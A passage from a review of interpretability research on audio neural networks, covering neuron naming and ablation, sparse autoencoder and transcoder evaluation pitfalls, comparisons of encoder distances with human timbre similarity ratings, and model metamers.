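Kawamura and colleagues needed a labelled dataset for every property. *AND* (Audio Network Dissection) instead uses language models to name units. One model writes a caption for each clip. Another summarises what the captions have in common for the clips that activate a unit most, and separately for those that activate it least. The method drops any point that appears in both summaries, such as "clear recording", and extracts the remaining sound-related terms. It can only find properties that appear in the captions, which are more likely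 to include a sound source such as a barking dog than an acoustic measure such as spectral centroid.

The researchers tested the names by removing every neuron associated with one class of everyday sound and measuring how the network's output scores changed. They repeated this for each of the 50 classes in three transformers. The table shows the average results.

| Network | Neurons removed | Score change, target class | Score change, other classes |
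|---|---|---|---|
| AST | 2,808 named | −10.73 | −6.83 |
| AST | 3,000 random | −13.52 | −13.48 |
| BEATs, fully fine-tuned | 2,677 named | −2.00 | −0.51 |
| BEATs, fully fine-tuned | 3,000 random | −0.55 | −0.55 |
| BEATs, only final layer trained on labels | 2,906 named | −0.65 | −0.55 |
| BEATs, only final layer trained on labels | 3,000 random | −0.72 | −0.73 |

In AST, removing random neurons did more damage overall than removing neurons named for the target class, but it damaged the target class and the others equally. The named neurons therefore matter somewhat more for the sound they are named after, though removing them still harms recognition of other sounds. In the version of BEATs that learned mostly without labels, choosing neurons by name made almost no difference. Its neurons may respond to more mixed sets of sounds, or other neurons may compensate for the missing ones.

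### Predicting a layer without explaining it

Sparse autoencoder features can also be targets for these interventions. Aparin and colleagues steered such features in Whisper, a speech-recognition transformer that sometimes detects speech where there is none. Steering them cut false detections by 70% with a negligible increase in word errors. The features therefore influence Whisper's output, but a feature can be useful for steering without matching one human concept.

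In *Faithful Is Not Interpretable* (2026), Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues compared seven audio encoders using sparse autoencoders, corrupted recordings, steering and ablation. They also trained sparse transcoders, which work like sparse autoencoders but here predict the next layer's activations from the current layer's. If each feature is understandable, the transcoder gives a readable account of how information moves between layers.

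The best predictions explained 99.8% of the variance in the next layer (R² = 0.998). Yet in Whisper-S, a transformer, Batra and colleagues found no routes of class-specific features between layers. Across all the layer transitions they measured, prediction quality correlated only weakly with feature specificity (0.123).

A high R² for predicting the next layer's activations is easy to reach in a transformer because each layer adds an update to the activations it receives and passes on the sum. Suppose the update accounts for 2% of the variance in the next layer and is uncorrelated with the rest. Copying the current layer would then give an R² of 0.98 without predicting any of the update, and predicting 90% of the update would raise it only to 0.998. A useful evaluation would therefore compare the R² with that from copying alone, or score only the update.

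A perfect prediction can come from the wrong mechanism. Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal on interpretability, describes a small model that outputs the absolute value of each input number. A faithful transcoder needs two features per number, one for positive values and one for negative values. When the input (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …) appears often in the training data, the transcoder instead learns a feature that detects this exact input and produces the matching output, although the original model has no such feature.

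The sparsity penalty causes this. The faithful solution uses three features with an activation of 1 each, for a total of 3. A single memorised feature, with an output direction of length 1, needs an activation of only √3 (≈ 1.73). Both solutions give the correct output, so training favours the memorised one for its lower penalty.

Testing on new inputs would expose memorisation, but not every wrong mechanism. Lange gives the example of multiplying by repeated addition or by the method taught in school, which always produce the same answer through different steps. Likewise, a transcoder that skips a middle step of the original computation can predict every output correctly and still misrepresent how the network produced it.

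Sparse autoencoders can have a related problem. In a synthetic test where Korznikov and colleagues knew the true features, autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. Interventions can help because an explanation should predict what happens when a researcher changes one of its features. In the absolute-value model, the memorised feature implies that the first three outputs depend on one another, but changing only the first input would show that they don't.

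Batra and colleagues also found that when they corrupted the recordings, Whisper-S's overall activations kept nearly the same direction, but the features its classifier relied on stopped firing. Its score fell more than any other encoder's. Overall activations can stay stable while these features change because a classifier may depend on a small part of a large vector. If an activation vector has length 10 and the component the classifier uses has length 1, removing that component leaves a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the original.

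CLAP-HTSAT uses a transformer as its audio encoder, unlike the convolutional version of CLAP that Gautam and colleagues studied. It gave the most compact result, with about eight sparse features on average holding most of the evidence for a label. The speech encoders spread the evidence over larger sets of less specific features. CLAP's training on captions may explain the difference, since captions often name the same sounds as the labels. Features outside that small set may still carry copies of the evidence, as Aparin and colleagues found in speech transformers.

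## Whether encoder distances match human judgments of timbre

The experiments on encoders and decoders that measured timbre mostly used instrument labels or the spectral centroid, as in the probes on codec latents and the correlations in the RAVE decoder. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured timbre more directly by asking people how different two sounds are. Researchers can compare those answers with distances inside a network.

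### How listeners map timbre

In *Acoustic and Categorical Dissimilarity of Musical Timbre*, Siedenburg, Jones-Mollerup and McAdams (2016) used half-second recordings of 14 instrument sounds, all at the same pitch (311 Hz). Six expert listeners first adjusted the volumes until the sounds seemed equally loud. Then 24 musicians rated pairs of the sounds from 1 (identical) to 9 (very dissimilar). Because pitch, loudness and duration were held equal, the ratings mostly reflect timbre.

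Multidimensional scaling places the sounds on a map so that the distances between them match such ratings as closely as possible. The method doesn't label the axes, so researchers correlate the sounds' positions with acoustic measures. In 1995, McAdams and colleagues found three axes, which correlated with the logarithm of the attack time (how long a note takes to build up), the spectral centroid, and how much the spectrum changes during the note. In *Music in Our Ears*, the first axis also correlated strongly with log attack time. Studies disagree on the number of axes, according to *The Timbre Perception Test (TPT)*.

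Listeners also seem to respond to what is making the sound. Siedenburg and colleagues predicted the ratings best (R² = 0.88) when they combined acoustic measures with categories such as instrument family. Listeners rated a familiar instrument and an unfamiliar synthetic sound as more dissimilar when the synthetic sound came first. A distance can't reproduce that effect because it is the same in both directions. Listeners also agreed less about these pairs, with an average correlation between raters of about 0.3, compared with 0.6–0.8 for other pairs.

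### What the centroid misses

The centroid corresponds to only one axis of the map. Playing a piano note backwards leaves its overall spectrum and centroid unchanged, but the note no longer sounds like a piano. Two steady sounds with the same centroid can also differ in timbre. Harmonics at 220, 440 and 660 Hz with energies of 2, 2 and 2 have a centroid of 440 Hz, and so do the same harmonics with energies of 3, 0 and 3. The second sound has no even harmonic, so it sounds hollower, somewhat like a low clarinet note.

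A unit that follows the centroid may be responding to pitch, which tends to rise with the centroid, or to recording quality. Suppose a note has energies of 4, 2 and 1 at the same three frequencies. Adding faint hiss, spread evenly up to 12,000 Hz and with 5% of the note's energy, raises the centroid from 346 to 615 Hz. Across a collection of recordings, a unit that appears to track brightness could therefore be responding to microphone noise. Test tones that vary pitch and brightness independently would need to vary hiss independently too.

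### Comparing networks with 21 listening experiments

In *Assessing the Alignment of Audio Representations with Timbre Similarity Ratings*, Tian, Lattner and Saitis (2025) combined 21 datasets from 11 published studies, which contain 334 sounds and 2,614 rated pairs. That is enough data to test a large network but too little to train one. The sounds last from about 0.1 to 4.4 seconds, so the researchers had to make the representations the same size before comparing them.

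| Representation | How it works | Treatment of length |
|---|---|---|
| MFCCs, multi-scale spectrograms, scattering transform | Fixed calculations | Average over time, or pad the shorter sound of a pair with silence |
| EnCodec (24 and 48 kHz), DAC, Music2Latent | Mainly convolutional compressors | Same |
| Complex Autoencoder | Learned filters designed to ignore transposition and time shifts | Same |
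| CDPAM (two versions) | Convolutional, trained on listeners' judgments of audio quality | Pad to 5 seconds |
| CLAP (three versions) | Transformers trained on sounds and captions | Pad to 7 or 10 seconds |
| Sound-matching network | Convolutional, trained to predict a synthesiser's settings from its sound | Pad or cut to 2 seconds |

Tian and colleagues trained the sound-matching network themselves, using 500,000 synthesised sounds. The pitch of these sounds varied at random, but the network was not trained to predict it.

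They computed two distances between each pair of sounds. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance between the network's activations for the two sounds, and the cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. They rescaled distances and ratings to run from 0 to 1 within each dataset, then compared them using five scores. Mean absolute error is the average difference between the distances and the ratings. The other four scores take each sound in turn as a reference and compare how people and the network rank the remaining sounds by similarity to it. Two are Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations. The third, NDCG, gives extra weight to the sounds most similar to the reference. The fourth, triplet agreement, is the percentage of cases in which people and the network agree on which of two sounds is closer to the reference, excluding cases where the two ratings differ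 by 0.1 or less.

The choice of distance can change the result. In an invented example, suppose a layer with two channels gives (3, 4) for a violin, (8, 6) for a cello and (0, 5) for a harp. The table shows the rescaled values, counting each sound's distance from itself as 0.

| | Listeners | Cosine distance | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violin and cello | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Violin and harp | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
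| Cello and harp | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean absolute error | – | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Triplet agreement | – | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Listeners judge the cello to be closer in timbre to the violin than the harp is. The harp is closer in ℓ2 distance, because the cello's activations are twice as large overall. Cosine distance ignores this difference in overall size.

### Statistics of intermediate layers

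The best representations came from the networks' middle layers. Tian and colleagues borrowed a technique from image style transfer that summarises each layer's activations without recording where in the sound they occurred. One version, which they name after Huang, keeps each channel's mean and standard deviation. The other, named after Gatys, multiplies every pair of channels at each position and sums the products, so it records which channels are active together. Tian and colleagues then joined the summaries from several layers.

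These style embeddings matched listeners' judgments better than the ordinary output did, both in the convolutional sound-matching network and in a CLAP transformer. The Huang version from CLAP performed best. Style embeddings can still reflect the attack even though they discard the order of events, because a filter that responds to sudden onsets raises its channel's mean wherever the onset occurs. This is important because attack time matters so much to listeners.

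In the sound-matching network, the style embeddings agreed closely with human judgments of timbre from early in training onward, while the output layer's agreement declined as training continued. Testing an untrained copy would show how much of the early agreement comes from the architecture.

Hand-crafted MFCCs outperformed many of the trained networks. CDPAM did poorly even though it was trained on human judgments, probably because those judgments were about distortion in speech. The 24 kHz EnCodec did better than the 48 kHz one, and Tian and colleagues attribute this to the 24 kHz model's stronger compression and more varied training data. The two models also differ in sampling rate and number of audio channels, so the cause is unclear.

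### How large are the differences?

Reviewers of Tian and colleagues' submission called the improvements over older methods modest or marginal, but the published paper describes the CLAP style embedding as markedly superior. The reviewers' summaries mention style embeddings only from the sound-matching network, so the CLAP version may have been added later.

Braun and Finkelstein (2026), in *FM Synthesizer Audio-Parameter Shared Embeddings*, give exact scores for some ordinary outputs on the same benchmark.

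| Representation | Triplet agreement |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| PANNs, a convolutional network trained to label YouTube clips | 61.4% |
| MFCCs | 68.7% |
| Three convolutional encoders trained on synthesiser sounds | 68–71% |
| LAION-CLAP, a transformer | 70.8–71.8% |

LAION-CLAP beats MFCCs by only two or three points. The three synthesiser-trained encoders share one design and differ only in the second network each trained alongside, yet their main outputs score from 68.3% to 71.0%. A three-point gap between two representations is therefore not much larger than the variation between similar training runs.

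The comparison with PANNs is more informative about learning because PANNs uses nearly the same convolutional design as the synthesiser-trained encoders. It scores seven to ten points lower, so the training must matter. The synthesiser sounds were all the same note at the same playing strength, so an encoder had to use timbre to tell them apart. PANNs was trained to label YouTube clips, a task for which many other differences between sounds are useful.

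Scores also vary greatly between listening studies. In an earlier comparison, *Acoustic Representations for Perceptual Timbre Similarity*, Vahidi, Hayes and colleagues (2021) considered only each sound's five nearest neighbours. OpenL3, a convolutional encoder, beat MFCCs on 10 of 16 datasets and lost on four. It averaged 62% against 59% for MFCCs, and Vahidi and colleagues saw no clear winner. The scattering transform ranged from 45% on two datasets to 88% on one that contains only clarinet sounds. The researchers suggest that acoustic measures work better on the clarinet dataset because all its sounds belong to the same category.

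CLAP's good results may come partly from grouping sounds by instrument family, since captions often name instruments. This grouping would match the part of the ratings that depends on category, even if CLAP represented acoustic differences no better than MFCCs. Scores on the clarinet dataset alone would help show whether CLAP represents those differences better, and reviewers asked Tian and colleagues for results by dataset.

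Padding could also affect the scores. A quarter-second note fills only 2.5% of CLAP's ten-second window, and one reviewer warned that the amount of silence might reveal the instrument. Most of the datasets use sounds of nearly equal length, which limits the problem.

### Good distances without a timbre unit

Agreement with listeners shows that a representation as a whole arranges sounds somewhat as people do, but not that any single channel represents timbre. Applying the same rotation to all activation vectors can mix every channel with every other, yet it leaves every ℓ2 and cosine distance unchanged. Two networks could therefore get identical scores even if one has a separate channel for attack time and the other spreads attack time over hundreds of channels.

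An encoder that represents timbre can also score low, because channels that follow something else can dominate the distance, as they can in a nearest-neighbour classifier. *Time–frequency scattering accurately models auditory similarities between instrumental playing techniques* addresses this by learning how much weight to give each measurement, so that distances match the groups into which listeners sort sounds. The same method would work on an encoder's channels if researchers tested it on new sounds and new listeners.

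Encoder distances also cannot show whether a decoder or classifier uses the information. CLAP is a partial exception because its output is itself a comparison between a sound and a text.

In *Do Joint Language-Audio Embeddings Encode Perceptual Timbre Semantics?*, Deng, Pardo and Pappas (2025) compared four models that match sounds with text against human ratings of timbre. The ratings came from an existing dataset in which 34 musically trained listeners rated 61 instruments on 16 words such as "bright" and "raspy". For each word, the researchers correlated these ratings with each model's similarity scores between the word and the instruments. LAION-CLAP had the highest average correlation, at only 0.117, and the other three were close to zero. The recordings differed in pitch, loudness and recording conditions, which may have hidden some of the agreement.

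Deng and colleagues then took equalisation and reverberation settings that people had associated with particular words and applied them, at five strengths, to the sounds of a guitar, a piano and a classical ensemble. In LAION-CLAP, stronger reverberation tended to bring the sound closer to the intended word in 83.3% of cases, but stronger equalisation did so in only 61.7%. Equalisation is the closer test of brightness because it changes the balance of frequencies. The sounds may also have moved closer to unrelated words, so these percentages alone don't show that the model associates each effect with the intended word in particular.

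Hebbar and McFee (2026), in *Investigating Timbre Representations in CLAP Across Modalities via Perturbations*, look for directions in CLAP's audio and text spaces that correspond to timbral qualities. This is closer to finding a feature than comparing whole representations is. For complete pieces of music, *On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches* (2026) provides judgments by 83 experts on 300 sets of three excerpts, with timbre rated separately from melody, harmony, rhythm and voice.

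### Sounds that match only inside the network

Ratings of existing recordings can't reveal every way in which a network differs from a listener. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, constructed sounds that produce nearly the same activations as a recording but may sound nothing like it. They call these sounds model metamers, and for speech they worked as follows:

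1. Play a clip of speech to a trained network and record the activations of one layer.
2. Start with white noise and adjust it by gradient descent until it produces almost the same activations in that layer.
3. Check that the match is far closer than for random pairs of clips, and that the network still recognises the same word.
4. Play the new sound to people and ask which of 793 words they hear.

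Metamers are different sounds that produce the same activations at a chosen layer of a network. They also produce the same activations at every later layer, because those layers receive their input from the matched one. For two convolutional networks trained to recognise words, people's ability to recognise the metamers fell sharply at the late layers, where the metamers sounded like noise.

A network must discard some information to recognise the same word from different speakers. But Feather and colleagues found that other networks also tended to fail to recognise the metamers that people failed to recognise. If the task required ignoring exactly the differences between a metamer and the original sound, other networks trained on that task should have recognised the metamers. Much of what each network ignores therefore seems specific to that network.

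Training and architecture both affect how easily people recognise the metamers. Training on small disturbances designed to cause errors made them easier to recognise, especially when the disturbances were applied to the output of the network's fixed model of the ear rather than to the waveform. In an earlier study, *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, reducing the aliasing caused by pooling also helped, but metamers from the deepest layers remained unrecognisable.

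The listeners in these experiments identified words, so the results do not directly measure timbre. They still show why a good score on 334 recorded or synthesised notes is limited evidence. A network could rank the differences between all those notes as people do and still give a violin and a burst of noise the same activations. To test timbre, researchers could synthesise a sound that produces the same activations as a violin note in one layer of EnCodec, then have listeners rate how different the two sounds are on the usual scale from 1 to 9. Repeating the test with an untrained encoder would show whether training makes sounds with matching activations more alike to listeners.
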